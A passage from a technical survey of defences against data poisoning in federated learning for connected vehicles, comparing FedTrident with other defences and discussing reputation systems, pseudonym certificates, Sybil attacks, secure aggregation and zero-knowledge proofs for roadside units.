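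The results for the EfficientNet-B1 network are typical of the comparison. Each cell gives source recall, then attack success rate, in per cent.

| Defence | Friction | Material | Unevenness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, plain averaging | 75.7 / 3.4 | 79.3 / 4.8 | 80.5 / 8.1 |
| Plain averaging | 38.1 / 33.0 | 51.2 / 25.2 | 39.4 / 29.4 |
| Krum | 4.9 / 69.3 | 42.9 / 20.1 | 43.7 / 26.7 |
| Median | 53.9 / 22.2 | 54.6 / 20.2 | 44.9 / 28.0 |
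| FoolsGold | 59.8 / 16.8 | 61.2 / 17.8 | 38.3 / 26.3 |
| FLAME | 52.4 / 21.0 | 32.0 / 14.3 | 50.3 / 20.2 |
| FLARE | 62.0 / 16.1 | 65.7 / 12.9 | 59.3 / 17.7 |
| DEFEND | 80.4 / 5.4 | 83.0 / 3.3 | 79.1 / 8.0 |
| FedTrident | 84.4 / 3.9 | 84.2 / 3.2 | 80.8 / 5.5 |

Krum's result on friction was far worse than having no defence, perhaps because the model it selected was often an attacker's.

Across the 18 combinations of network and task, FedTrident beat the best other defence by an average of 9.49 points in source recall and 4.47 in attack success rate. Much of this gain came from networks that the DEFEND paper had not included. DEFEND matched the attack-free level on its original three networks, but on the friction task with DenseNet-121 its source recall was 59.5%, compared with 78.0% without an attack and 74.7% for FedTrident. With MobileNet-V3, the figures were 63.4%, 72.2% and 77.0% respectively.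 A defence can thus appear fully effective on the networks its designers used and fall short on others, which is a reason for independent tests of FedTrident.

In the combined task, attackers relabelled wet mud as dry, smooth asphalt. FedTrident's average source recall was 74.4% and its attack success rate was 0.6%, close to the 75.3% and 0.3% recorded without an attack. The best of the other defences had 66.2% and 10.2%.

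Removing parts of FedTrident shows where the protection comes from. For ResNet-18 on friction:

| Version | Source recall | Attack success rate | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection only | 61.0% | 14.0% | 83.3% |
| Detection and exclusion | 75.0% | 3.8% | 84.7% |
| With subtraction as well | 88.0% | 1.7% | 85.2% |
| No attack, plain averaging | 72.3% | 5.8% | 85.3% |

Exclusion raised source recall substantially in every setting, by 11.26 points on average, and subtraction added another 4.78. Detection alone therefore lets many poisoned models through, even though all attackers behave alike.

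The last two rows are surprising because removing an attack should at best restore the attack-free model, yet source recall ended almost 16 points above it. The overshoot described above may be the cause, since subtracting more poison than remains would make the model less likely to label anything dry. The optional check may also contribute, because it rejects models whose recall drops for the suspected class but does not check recall for the other classes. Chance can't be ruled out either, as the paper doesn't report the spread between runs. Whatever the cause, it had little effect on overall accuracy in this case. Averaged over all 18 combinations, FedTrident's accuracy was 79.1%, about a point below the attack-free 80.3%, while its source recall was about five points higher.

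### Changing attacks and uneven data

Liu and Papadimitratos also tested attackers who switch target labels during training. In the friction task, the attackers relabelled water as "wet" for ten rounds and as "dry" for the remaining 50. With EfficientNet-B1, FedTrident reached a source recall of 78.9% and an attack success rate of 2.9%, compared with 69.6% and 10.2% for DEFEND. Across the three tasks, it beat the best other defence by an average of 12.24 points in source recall and 6.88 points in attack success rate. FedTrident identifies the suspected neurons again in every round, so a single switch has little effect on its performance. The test did not include attackers who split into groups with different targets, or who stay honest in some rounds to protect their ratings.

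To test the effect of uneven data, Liu and Papadimitratos varied a parameter $\alpha$ that controls how evenly the classes are spread among vehicles. A lower value means more uneven data. They raised it from 1, the value in all their other tests, up to a perfectly even division. FedTrident's source recall stayed between 78.9% and 84.4%, and its attack success rate between 3.4% and 3.9%. More even data therefore did no harm, but the experiment did not test data more uneven than the default.

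The FedTrident paper calls a data split with $\alpha = 1$ strongly uneven, whereas *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning* calls it mild. If each vehicle's shares of the six friction classes are drawn from a Dirichlet distribution with $\alpha = 1$, only about 5% of vehicles have less than 1% of their images in any given class. Data varies more between vehicles in real fleets, where a car that spends the summer in southern Spain, for example, has no pictures of snow.

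The same paper tested the extreme case, where each client has examples of only one class, and found that splitting the updates into two groups no longer works. The updates formed one cluster for each class. Attackers who relabelled the digit 7 as 1 ended up close to honest clients who really had 1s, because both sets of updates pushed the model to answer "1" more often. Similarly, a car relabelling water as dry would resemble an honest car that has only driven on dry roads. For such data, the paper replaces the two groups with HDBSCAN and compares clusters that affect the same neuron most. FedTrident has no equivalent procedure.

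### Two groups in every round

FLARE's reason for avoiding a fixed number of groups still applies to its successors. A Gaussian mixture with two groups normally splits the vehicles in two even when all of them are honest. Its probabilities show how certain each assignment is, but the server still has to accept or reject each model. Ding, Yang and Huang describe how sorting clients into trusted and untrusted groups can shut honest clients out of the trusted group and let malicious ones hide in it.

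As the server excludes attackers, rounds without an attacker become more common. If the server caught every attack, it would exclude each attacker after its third participation, which comes after 15 rounds on average. By round 30, it would have excluded about 96% of the attackers. Many of the remaining rounds would then contain only honest vehicles, and the server would still flag some of those vehicles.

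The ratings can absorb only a limited number of false alarms. Suppose the server flags an honest vehicle with probability $q$ each time, independently. A participation is the $n$th detection in a row with probability $q^n(1-q)$, so the average penalty is

$$0.15\sum_{n\ge1} n\,q^n(1-q) = \frac{0.15\,q}{1-q},$$

and the average reward is $0.05(1-q)$. The two are equal at $q \approx 0.21$. An honest vehicle flagged more often than that tends to drift towards exclusion. At $q = 0.5$, it loses 0.125 per participation on average and would be out after six or seven. In practice the alarms would not be independent, because the same unusual roads make the same vehicles stand out each time. Excluding an honest vehicle also triggers the subtraction, so the shared model loses what that vehicle taught it as well as what it might still have learned from it.

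Which honest vehicles the server wrongly rejects depends on how it picks the poisoned group. *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack* multiplies each group's share of the vehicles by a measure of its spread (the average, over its members, of the largest angle to another member) and rejects the group with the lower result. Suppose 18 honest cars have driven on similar roads and have a spread of 40°, while two honest cars from the mountains have a spread of 70°. The results are $0.9 \times 40 = 36$ and $0.1 \times 70 = 7$, so the server rejects the two mountain cars. FedTrident uses only density, so on these figures it would reject the 18 ordinary cars and build the new model from the other two.

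The published results show no sign of such a failure. Liu and Papadimitratos also ran FedTrident with no malicious vehicles, and few source-class images were classified as the target class. But they report only the attack success rate for those runs, and they never report how many honest vehicles were rejected or excluded. With images divided fairly evenly, losing many honest vehicles might hardly affect accuracy, but it would lower accuracy in a fleet where two cars hold all the pictures of ice.

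A simple precaution would be to fit both one group and two, and to reject vehicles only if two groups describe the data clearly better. The Bayesian information criterion, a standard score that penalises extra groups, can be used to compare the two fits. The 1,026 numbers for each of the 20 vehicles would first need to be reduced to a few dimensions.

### What a roadside unit could run

FedTrident relies on one trusted server that handles 20 models in every round. A roadside unit with five vehicles could easily do the neuron analysis, because ResNet-18's output layer for six classes has only 3,078 of the model's about 11 million parameters, and the work grows linearly with the number of vehicles.

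Splitting five vehicles into two groups is much harder to justify. If 30% of the fleet is malicious, about 16% of random groups of five contain no attacker and 37% contain exactly one. In more than half of the rounds, therefore, there are too few attackers for the roadside unit to measure the density of an attacker group. If 5% of the fleet is malicious, 77% of the groups contain no attacker, and a forced split would usually reject honest vehicles without removing an attacker.

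The roadside unit could instead send the changes in each vehicle's output layer to a central server. For ResNet-18, these are about 12 kilobytes per vehicle, compared with 42.65 megabytes for the model. The server could group the vehicles of many roadside units together and report which models to leave out. This would work best if all the roadside units started the round from the same shared model, since otherwise the changes would also reflect the different starting points. The edge would lose some independence, because each roadside unit would have to wait for the server's results before averaging.

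The optional check is fast enough to run locally. It tests one combined model instead of each vehicle's, and the small Jetson computer used in the experiments takes about 10 milliseconds per image with ResNet-18, so 200 labelled images take about two seconds.

Transmission could be the tighter limit. At 10 megabits per second, ResNet-18 takes 34 seconds each way to download and upload, a total of 68 seconds, while a car may spend only 50 seconds in range. MobileNet-V3, at 5.81 megabytes, takes less than five seconds each way. Even with the smaller model, a car would complete only a round or two before leaving, and FedTrident needs at least three detections to exclude it. At the next roadside unit, the car's rating would start again at 0.80 unless it were transferred from the previous one.

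## Carrying a vehicle's record from one edge node to the next

The next roadside unit needs a way to find a car's record and a reason to trust it. Finding the record is hard because cars regularly change the identity they broadcast. These changes are meant to prevent tracking, but they also separate cars from their records.

### Certificates that hide the car

A car that signed every message with the same certificate would leave a trail of signed positions. It uses a series of pseudonym certificates instead. Khodaei, Jin and Papadimitratos (2017), in *SECMACE*, describe a system that divides the knowledge of who owns which pseudonym between two authorities:

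1. An identity authority registers the car and gives it a long-term certificate.
2. The car asks the identity authority for a ticket covering a certain period. Its request contains the name of the pseudonym authority it wants to use, but mixed with a random number and scrambled so that the identity authority cannot read it. The ticket does not identify the car.
3. The car takes the ticket to the pseudonym authority, which checks that the scrambled name is its own and issues pseudonyms for successive parts of the period.

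The identity authority knows the car but not its pseudonyms. The pseudonym authority knows which pseudonyms it issued for each ticket, but not who owns them or whether two tickets came from the same car. If a car misbehaves, a third body can ask the pseudonym authority to trace the pseudonym to its ticket, and the identity authority to trace the ticket to the car's long-term certificate. Both authorities can then revoke what they issued.

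*A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (Brecht, Therriault and colleagues, 2018) describes a US design in which one entry in a revocation list can cover all of a car's later certificates without exposing those it used before it misbehaved. Getting such lists to vehicles in time is still a challenge, according to *The Key to Intelligent Transportation* (2016). Getting them to roadside units should be easier, because those units can store long lists.

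But full revocation is too severe for most bad updates, such as those caused by a dirty camera, because other vehicles would also stop accepting the car's collision warnings. A training system needs a milder penalty that doesn't affect the car's safety messages.

### Linking updates within one training task

FedTrident links a car's updates through pseudonyms that, according to Liu and Papadimitratos, last only minutes to hours. Excluding even a persistent attacker takes about 15 rounds on average, so for one hour-long pseudonym to cover all 15, each round could last no more than four minutes.

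There are several ways to make the link last longer. A car could keep one pseudonym for the whole task. The pseudonym authority could confirm that two pseudonyms came from the same ticket, which would extend the link to perhaps a trip or a day. The identity authority could issue each car one certificate per training task, so that its record lasts only as long as the task.

Any such link also reveals where the car has been, because the operator knows where each roadside unit is. If a certificate appears at the same two roadside units every weekday at 8:05 and 8:20, it probably belongs to a commuter, and the operator could work out roughly where that person lives and works. The car could instead carry its own signed score and show only that. But a car with a bad score could discard it and present itself as new.

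### One car posing as many

An attacker with several valid pseudonyms can pose as several vehicles, which is known as a Sybil attack. *Survey on Misbehavior Detection in Cooperative Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2016) notes that the credential system affects which detection methods work, mainly by making this attack easier or harder.

The US design makes it fairly easy for one compromised car to pose as many. Brecht and colleagues considered certificates that each last five minutes, but a car would need 105,120 a year and more than 95% would go unused, since the average daily commute takes less than an hour. They chose instead to give each car at least 20 certificates that are all valid for the same week. They acknowledge this risk of overlapping certificates and rely on secure hardware to protect the signing keys. If that protection fails and a car submits an update under each of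 its 20 certificates, it can outvote four honest cars 20 to 4.

SECMACE allows each car only one valid pseudonym at a time. This is hard to enforce with several pseudonym authorities because, as *Security and Privacy in Vehicular Social Networks* (2020) explains, privacy rules forbid them to share their records, so none can see what a car has obtained from the others. The tickets solve this because the identity authority issues each car only one per period, and each works at only one pseudonym authority.

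A car can appear to be a new vehicle each time it changes its pseudonym. If it does so during a training round, it can submit two updates in that round. Under one of the policies Khodaei and colleagues propose, all cars change pseudonyms at the same moments, to prevent anyone from linking pseudonyms by their timing. Roadside units could use the same timetable and finish each round before the next change.

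### Sharing opinions on a blockchain

*Reliable Federated Learning for Mobile Networks* (Kang, Xiong and colleagues, 2019) proposed an early system for sharing reliability scores, which it calls reputation. The organisation that wants a model, called the task publisher, selects vehicles whose reputation exceeds a threshold. After training, it records each poisoned or lazy update as a negative interaction. It then adds its opinion of each vehicle to a consortium blockchain, a shared ledger that only approved computers can add to and whose old entries nobody can secretly change. Roadside units and base stations run the ledger, and other task publishers can read it.

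The opinions use subjective logic, which separates a bad record from a short one. In its standard form, a vehicle with $r$ good and $s$ bad interactions has belief $b$, disbelief $d$ and uncertainty $u$:

$$b = \frac{r}{r+s+2}, \qquad d = \frac{s}{r+s+2}, \qquad u = \frac{2}{r+s+2}.$$

A vehicle's score is $b + a\,u$, where $a$ is the trust given to a vehicle with no history. With $a=0.5$, a vehicle with eight good interactions and two bad ones scores 0.75, and a new one scores 0.5. Kang and colleagues also weight past interactions in three ways and combine the publisher's own opinion with those of other publishers.

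The blockchain prevents anyone from changing an opinion later, but it does not ensure that the opinion is correct. Kang and colleagues suggest using FoolsGold to detect poisoned updates when data are uneven. FoolsGold can mistake two honest cars on similar roads for accomplices, and the ledger would preserve that mistake. Kang and colleagues also assume that the task publisher is honest. Because the ledger is open, it could reveal which tasks a car has taken part in, information that pseudonyms are meant to hide.

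### A filter that ignores the other vehicles

*Blockchain-Based Federated Learning in Mobile Edge Networks* (Wang, Li and Liu, 2021) describes a system in which edge servers run the blockchain, screen updates and hand vehicles over to one another. A vehicle that moves to a new edge server reports which server it came from. The servers also share lists of the vehicles selected for each round, so a vehicle can download the model from one server and upload its result to another if it drives out of range before it finishes training.

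The task publisher supplies a small test set, which the edge servers keep secret from the vehicles. For each model $w_k$ received in round $t$, the edge server computes a self-reliability score,

$$\Lambda_k = \left(1+\frac{0.5}{t}\right)\alpha_k - D_k, \qquad D_k = \|w_k - w\|^2,$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the model's accuracy on the test set and $w$ the shared model that the vehicle started from. A separate direction test multiplies the new parameters by the old ones and adds up the signs of the products. If the total is zero or negative, $D_k$ becomes infinite. The edge server rejects any model whose score is below a threshold chosen by hand.

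For example, a model with 90% accuracy and a squared distance of 0.2 scores $1.05 \times 0.9 - 0.2 = 0.745$ in round 10. The score does not depend on the other vehicles' updates, so Wang and colleagues argue that the filter still works when most of an edge server's vehicles are malicious.

The edge server then combines the accepted models by fitting a line through the sorted values of each parameter and giving less weight to models far from the line. A cloud server averages the results from all edge servers. The blockchain stores a fingerprint of each model with its scores, and each vehicle's payment is proportional to the weight its model had.

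The simulation used MNIST digits and 50 vehicles, with ten assigned at random to each of five edge servers. One attack multiplied models by −10, and another set every parameter to 100. The line-fitting method alone did about as well as the full system when 20% of vehicles were malicious, but it failed to converge at 40% or 60%, while the full system still worked. Under the −10 attack, plain averaging stayed below 50% accuracy even with 20% of vehicles malicious.

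The defence fails at 40% because some edge servers lose their honest majority. If 20 of the 50 vehicles are malicious, each server has about a 35% chance of having five or more of them among its ten, so one or two of the five servers would typically lose their majority. With ten malicious vehicles, the chance for each server is only 2%.

### Does it survive a malicious majority?

The results support the claim for crude attacks. Multiplying a model by −10 reverses every sign, so the model fails the direction test. Setting all 21,840 parameters to 100 gives a squared distance of about 218 million, while the accuracy term cannot exceed 1.5. Almost any threshold would separate such models from honest ones, whether they came from 10% or 90% of the vehicles.

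The third attack was a backdoor meant to make the model read marked images as the digit 2. Its success rate stayed at 9.54%. About a tenth of the MNIST test images really are 2s, so a clean model would score roughly the same if the measurement included those images. But the attackers trained for twice as many passes as honest vehicles, with a step size ten times as large. Their models could have moved up to 20 times as far from the shared model, making the squared distance up to 400 times as large. An attacker who trained a backdoor with the ordinary settings would be much harder to detect.

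A reversed update of ordinary length can also pass the direction test, because the test compares whole models instead of changes. Suppose two parameters of the shared model are (3, 4). An honest vehicle moves them to (3.3, 4.4) and an attacker moves them to (2.7, 3.6). All the signs are positive and both squared distances are 0.25, so only accuracy can separate the two models. If the honest model is 91% accurate and the malicious one 89%, their scores differ by about 0.02. The threshold would have to fall within that gap, and an honest vehicle with unusual data might score lower than the attacker.

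Wang and colleagues note that with uneven data, honest models can be less accurate than malicious ones early in training. Yet their formula multiplies accuracy by 1.5 in the first round and by 1.01 in the fiftieth, so it gives accuracy the most weight early on, when accuracy is least informative. The extra weight may be meant to offset the longer updates of early training.

The threshold would also need to be reset for each model. If training changes every parameter by 0.01, the squared distance is about 2.2 for the digit network. For a ResNet-18 with 11 million parameters, it is about 1,100, a penalty too large for any accuracy gain to offset.

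The second method also still needs an honest majority after filtering. If six of an edge server's ten vehicles are malicious and the filter keeps all four honest models, it must remove at least three malicious ones for the honest models to outnumber the rest. It is therefore more accurate to say that the system survives a malicious majority if the filter first removes enough attackers to put them in the minority.

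The system also assumes that edge servers follow the procedure. One dishonest server could leak the test set or record false scores. Other servers could not recompute a score from the blockchain alone, since it contains only the model's fingerprint. The blockchain carries each vehicle's record from server to server, but the servers use the record only for payment and select vehicles at random, so a vehicle caught in one round can train again in the next.

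### Digital twins and device checks

More recent designs use the record to select or weight vehicles. *A Trust-based Client Selection Framework for Federated Learning* (2025) combines a vehicle's reputation with its context and available resources. On MNIST, it converged and resisted malicious vehicles better than random selection. Random selection is a weak baseline, and the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from reputation.

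Zia, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Federated Transfer Learning in Digital Twin-Based Vehicular Networks*, keep the record in the cloud with the vehicle's digital twin, a virtual copy that follows the state of the real car. This solves the problem of finding the record, since the twin stays in one place while the car moves. Its reputation $R$ changes by

$$R \leftarrow R + \alpha Q - \beta M,$$

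where $Q$ is a data quality score, $M$ is 1 if the vehicle has acted maliciously and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fixed weights. A vehicle's share of the average is proportional to $R$, and the system excludes vehicles below a threshold. A blockchain stores every change.

Each vehicle calculates $Q$ itself, from factors such as the completeness of its data, the condition of the car and how safely it drives. A malicious vehicle can therefore give itself the highest score, and it has an incentive to do so because Zia and colleagues suggest rewarding high reputations with lower taxes or tolls. A well-maintained car with a careful driver may also be running compromised software. The formula does not specify how to determine $M$.

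The reputation also has no upper limit. If a good round adds 0.1 and detected malicious behaviour subtracts 0.5, a vehicle gains 10 points over 100 honest rounds. If it then attacks in every round and the system detects every attack, the vehicle loses a net 0.4 points a round and takes 25 rounds to lose what it gained. In a group with four newcomers at 0.5 each, a vehicle with 10 points has 83% of the total weight.

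Accuracy was 82.2%, compared with 72.1% for ordinary federated learning, but Zia and colleagues attribute the gain to starting from pre-trained models for each type of vehicle. They did not simulate any attacks, so the experiment does not test the reputation system.

Puppala (2026), in *Zero-Trust Federated Learning for Connected Aftermarket Devices*, relies less on history. Aftermarket devices, such as diagnostic plugs fitted after a car's sale, can stay in use for years under different owners. "Zero trust" means checking a device at every request instead of trusting it permanently once it has been admitted. Before accepting an update, the system considers four kinds of evidence:

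- how the update's length and direction compare with the others in the round
- whether the update makes the model worse on held-out data
- the device's security state, including how recently it proved that its software is intact (called attestation)
- how the update compares with the client's earlier accepted updates

The system combines these into a score from 0 to 1. It accepts updates above 0.62 if they also pass mandatory checks, rejects those below 0.45 and gives the rest less weight.

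| | Accepted with full weight |
|---|---|
| All updates, no attack | 91.4% |
| Honest updates, 20% of clients malicious | 88.9% |
| Malicious updates, 20% of clients malicious | 18.7% |

At these rates, malicious updates make up 20% of those received but about 5% of those accepted with full weight. The trained model detected 84.2% of intrusions, compared with 72.1% for the trimmed mean. The paper gives the figure for plain averaging as 61.2% in the text and 69.0% in a table.

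All the data were synthetic, including the devices' security states, so how well those states separated honest devices from malicious ones depended on how Puppala generated them. The clients were 12 vendors rather than individual cars, and about eight took part in each round.

A device check is still attractive at the roadside because it works on a car that the roadside unit has never encountered. It can detect altered software, but not a vehicle whose intact software is training on wrong labels. It also makes some honest devices lose influence. Puppala gives the example of a heatwave that changes temperature and voltage readings, which could make honest updates look suspicious. The system can respond by requesting a new attestation, more data or a human review.

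### Behaving well first and attacking later

A good record shows how a vehicle behaved in the past, but Shahariar and Phillips (2025) warn in *A Survey of Security Threats and Trust Management* that a trustworthy vehicle may not stay trustworthy. An attacker can deliberately build up a good reputation, or malware can infect a vehicle that has been honest for years. Valid certificates do not protect against this, because the attacker has them too.

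The usual reply is to let old behaviour count for less. After each update, the edge node can calculate

$$R \leftarrow \lambda R + (1-\lambda)\,x,$$

where $x$ is 1 for an accepted update and 0 for a flagged one. Suppose it ignores vehicles below 0.5 but continues to test their updates. With $\lambda = 0.9$, a vehicle with a perfect record falls below 0.5 after seven flagged updates in a row. With $\lambda = 0.7$, it takes only two.

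Faster forgetting has two drawbacks. An attacker with a score of zero can get back above 0.5 after two good updates when $\lambda = 0.7$, compared with seven when $\lambda = 0.9$. False alarms also harm honest vehicles more. If the edge node wrongly flags 20% of a vehicle's updates, the vehicle's score averages 0.8. Two false alarms in a row are then enough to exclude it when $\lambda = 0.7$, compared with five when $\lambda = 0.9$. FedTrident avoids the first drawback by making penalties larger than rewards, but this makes false alarms even more harmful.

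### Starting again under a new identity

An attacker can also abandon a bad record. If FedTrident gave each new pseudonym a new rating, an attacker would benefit from changing pseudonyms after every detection, and the server would never exclude it.

A low starting rating removes this incentive but puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage. If vehicles started at 0.20 and earned 0.05 for each accepted update, they would need 12 accepted updates to reach FedTrident's usual starting value of 0.80, and a vehicle takes part only about that many times in the whole simulation. If updates were weighted by rating, a newcomer at 0.20 beside four vehicles at 1.00 would have 4.8% of the weight, compared with 20% under equal weighting. If that newcomer were the only vehicle that had driven on ice, the model would learn about ice roughly a quarter as fast as it would under equal weighting.

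A low starting rating also gives little protection against Sybil attacks. Twenty false identities rated 0.20 each have a combined weight of 4, the same as four fully trusted cars. A low starting rating therefore works only if something else limits how many identities a car can have.

SECMACE's ticket system could work better. The identity authority could issue special tickets for training and refuse them to cars that the resolution process has identified as repeat attackers. A roadside unit would then not need a car's history, because a valid training pseudonym would show that the car is not barred. Newcomers could start with normal trust, and the identity authority would not learn where the car had been. However, a barred car could still take part until its current pseudonyms expired, and the authority would need a way to reinstate cars, for example after a repair or a sale.

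### False ratings

Barring a car depends on reports from edge nodes, but a dishonest node could falsely praise its accomplices or accuse honest cars. *Scaling Pseudonymous Authentication for Large Mobile Systems* (2019) warns that if vehicles can report each other for misbehaviour, one car with several pseudonyms could cast several votes. Some systems rate only one side, and the survey *Trustworthy Federated Learning* (2023) criticises one of them, TrustWorker, for keeping records on workers but not on the organisations that hire them.

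A roadside unit can give its own observations of a car more weight than the ratings it receives, but it has no observations of a car that has just arrived. It could instead take the median of the ratings. If three of five edge nodes rate a car at 0.9 and two falsely rate it at 0, the mean is 0.54 but the median is still 0.9. With three false ratings of 0, the median is 0, so this method needs an honest majority of raters.

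Honest edge nodes can also agree on a wrong rating. If they all test models on photographs of dry asphalt, each may wrongly flag the same car from the mountains. Sharing records could make this worse, because the next node might reject the car before looking at its update instead of giving it a new chance. Edge nodes could reduce this problem by recording which road conditions a model failed on, along with the score. The next node could then ignore failures that do not matter on its own roads, provided it had some assurance, such as a cryptographic proof, that the test took place as described.

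## Proving that vehicles and edge nodes followed the rules

A zero-knowledge proof can convince someone that a hidden number meets a condition, or that a computation followed an agreed rule, without revealing the underlying data. An edge node could use one to prove that it screened updates as promised. A vehicle, which has good reason to keep its updates secret, could use one to prove that an update meets a condition without revealing the update.

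### What an update gives away

When a fully connected network is trained on a single image with pixel values $x$, a neuron in the first layer has weight gradient $\delta x$ and bias gradient $\delta$, where $\delta$ is the neuron's error signal. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives the image. If the weight gradient is (−0.1, −0.4) and the bias gradient is −0.5, the two pixels were 0.2 and 0.8.

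Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020), in *Inverting Gradients*, proved that any input to a fully connected layer can be reconstructed from its gradients. They also reconstructed high-resolution images from the gradients of deep networks, and found that averaging over several images or training steps did not protect the user. In tests by Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, however, attacks that used only the update gave poor reconstructions, and several steps of local training made them worse. Their upper bound on the reconstruction error contains a term proportional to the square root of the batch size, so that term is eight times larger for 64 images than for one. A server that tampers with the model it sends out can recover images much better, but clients can detect the tampering.

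*Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning* (2026), which deals with motion-sensor data, warns that a server can match updates to individual vehicles. Changing pseudonyms would do little to prevent this.

### Hiding updates with masks

Secure aggregation gives the edge node the sum of the updates but not the individual updates. Suppose vehicles A, B and C have the updates 3, 5 and 4. Each pair agrees on a secret number, which one vehicle adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. A and B choose 7, A and C choose 2, and B and C choose 6.

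| Vehicle | Update | Masks | Value sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | +7, +2 | 12 |
| B | 5 | −7, +6 | 4 |
| C | 4 | −2, −6 | −4 |

The values sent add up to 12, the sum of the updates. Real systems do this arithmetic modulo a large number, so that each value looks random. If C drives away before sending, the other two values add up to 16 instead of 8, because C's masks no longer cancel. The remaining vehicles then have to help reconstruct the missing masks, which takes extra messages. Small groups are also a problem, because an edge node that secretly controls four vehicles out of five can work out the fifth vehicle's update by subtraction.

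The masks hide the individual updates that the edge node needs for screening. It cannot compute distances for Krum, compare directions for FLTrust, run a vehicle's model on clean images or examine its output neurons. If B sends a poisoned −500, the edge node sees a strange total but cannot tell which vehicle to exclude. General methods for computing on hidden data could run such rules, but in *RoFL*, Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021) consider their overhead prohibitive. In RoFL, each vehicle instead proves only that its hidden update is no longer than an agreed limit.

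### Proving a length without revealing the update

The vehicle first publishes a commitment to each parameter. A commitment hides a value but prevents the vehicle from changing it later. To commit to $v$, the vehicle picks a random number $r$ and computes

$$C = g^{v} h^{r},$$

where $g$ and $h$ are public and the arithmetic is modulo a public number. With $g=2$, $h=3$ and arithmetic modulo 23, a vehicle with the update (3, 4) and the random numbers 5 and 3 publishes 12 and 18. Multiplying commitments adds the hidden values. The product of 12 and 18 is 9 modulo 23, and so is $2^{7} \cdot 3^{8}$, a commitment to $3+4$. Anyone could break this toy version by trying every possibility, so real systems use numbers of about 250 bits.

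The vehicle then has to prove statements about what it has hidden. The basic building block proves that it knows the secret $x$ behind a public value $y = g^x$. The vehicle picks a random $k$ and sends $t = g^k$. The edge node replies with a random challenge $c$, the vehicle answers $z = k + cx$, and the edge node checks that

$$g^{z} = t\,y^{c}.$$

The random $k$ keeps $x$ hidden. A vehicle that doesn't know $x$ can prepare for one challenge, but it can't answer two different challenges with the same $k$, because it could then calculate $x$ from the answers. The vehicle can avoid the exchange of messages by taking the challenge from a hash (a digital fingerprint) of everything it has sent so far.

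For the update (3, 4) and a length limit of 6, a proof built from such pieces goes as follows:

1. The vehicle commits to the squares 9 and 16, and proves that they are the squares of the parameters it committed to.
2. The edge node multiplies these two commitments, which gives a commitment to 25.
3. The vehicle proves that $36 - 25 = 11$ is not negative. It commits to the binary digits of 11, proves that each is 0 or 1, and proves that together they make the right number.
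4. It proves in the same way that each parameter lies between −6 and 6.

The last step is needed because the hidden values wrap round. If they wrapped at 101, the update (10, 4) would pass, because its squared length of 116 would become 15.

### What a length limit stops

In tests by Lycklama and colleagues, a single malicious client could plant a backdoor in one round by multiplying its update by 30 for handwritten digits or by 100 for small photographs. A limit on the update's length prevented this, but was much less effective against a client that attacked in every round and targeted rare inputs. A backdoor for 7s written in the European style reached 50% success after 75 rounds, and one for photographs of a particular airline's planes took 500. Adding an artificial mark to common images made them rare enough for the same approach to work, so a backdoor like the Off-Track Attack on path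 prediction could probably get past the limit too.

A length limit also lets reversed updates through. RoFL can set the limit at 1.5 times the median update length, but clients report their own lengths, so three attackers in a group of five could raise the limit as far as they liked.

### Secure FLOATING: neighbours that vouch for each other

Khan and Ozbay (2025), in *Secure FLOATING*, rely on neighbours instead. Their conclusion credits zero-knowledge proofs with protecting the integrity of updates, but the protocol contains none, and they report no proving or verification times. It works like this:

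1. Cars, e-bikes and pedestrians' phones tell everyone in range where they intend to be over the next few seconds.
2. Each neighbour predicts the same movement with a small model, and endorses the sender if the average difference is below a threshold.
3. Each participant splits its model update into random shares that add up to the update, and sends them to its neighbours.
4. Each neighbour adds up the shares it has received and writes the result to a shared ledger. These results add up to the sum of all the updates.
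5. Only updates from participants endorsed by a majority of their neighbours should enter the shared model.

The paper illustrates the sharing with three nodes that hold the distances 0, 5.5 and 4.5. After exchanging shares, their sums are 6, 3 and 1 (the paper misprints the 3 as a 2). They then exchange these sums, and each node calculates a mean of 3.33. Khan and Ozbay treat matching means as validation. But if one node adds 100 to its sum and sends the same false figure to everyone, the means still match even though they are all wrong.

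Splitting an update into shares hides it but doesn't check it, and the shares of a poisoned update look as random as any others. The endorsement is evidence that a car moved as announced, but not that it trained correctly, so an endorsed car could still send a reversed update. The last step, removing an update, is also difficult in practice because every neighbour has to leave out its share. If one neighbour fails to do so, its share stays in the total as a random error.

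For further privacy, each node adds noise to its update. The final formula sets the scale of the noise on each parameter to $\sqrt{d}\,\Delta/\varepsilon$, where $d$ is the number of parameters, $\Delta$ the maximum length of any update and $\varepsilon$ the privacy budget. For the smallest model tested, which has 83,970 parameters, setting $\varepsilon = 1$ would make the noise scale on each parameter about 290 times the maximum length of a whole update. The reported accuracy is very unlikely to have come from runs with that much noise.

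The experiments simulated traffic on Flatbush Avenue in Brooklyn, using data from a New York pilot project with about 8,000 vehicles. The models predicted trajectories with 92 to 99.8% accuracy. With half of the nodes announcing false trajectories and a radio range of 300 metres, neighbours endorsed about 75% of all nodes. If only half of the nodes were honest, at least half of the attackers must have been endorsed, but Khan and Ozbay count this result as a success.

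Two nodes had to be in range of each other for at least 5 seconds to count as neighbours. At the standard range of 100 metres, two cars passing in opposite directions at 20 metres per second are in range for exactly 5 seconds. Training even the smallest model took almost 12 seconds, so the cars would have to do it before they met.

### Nautilus: recorded plans and spot checks

Roadside units can cheat as well. One might give a rival brand's cars unfavourable training tasks, or throw away their updates and blame the connection. Vehicles, for their part, might claim to have slow computers to get a lighter workload, or skip the training and send something worthless. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Nautilus*, try to hold both sides to account:

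1. The roadside unit draws up a plan. For each vehicle, it sets the number of passes over the data, the share of parameter changes to send and the number of bits for each.
2. It records a hash of the plan on a blockchain before sending out the plan and the model. Vehicles can check that the plan they receive matches the hash.
3. Each vehicle trains, keeps its largest changes, rounds them and sends them to the roadside unit. A hash of this update goes on the blockchain, along with the settings the vehicle says it used.
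4. The blockchain software compares those settings with the plan and provisionally accepts the updates that match.
5. It selects 5% of the updates at random, and the vehicles that sent them must supply a zero-knowledge proof that they followed the plan. If a proof fails, the system discards the update, lowers the vehicle's reputation and may exclude it.
6. The roadside unit averages the accepted updates.

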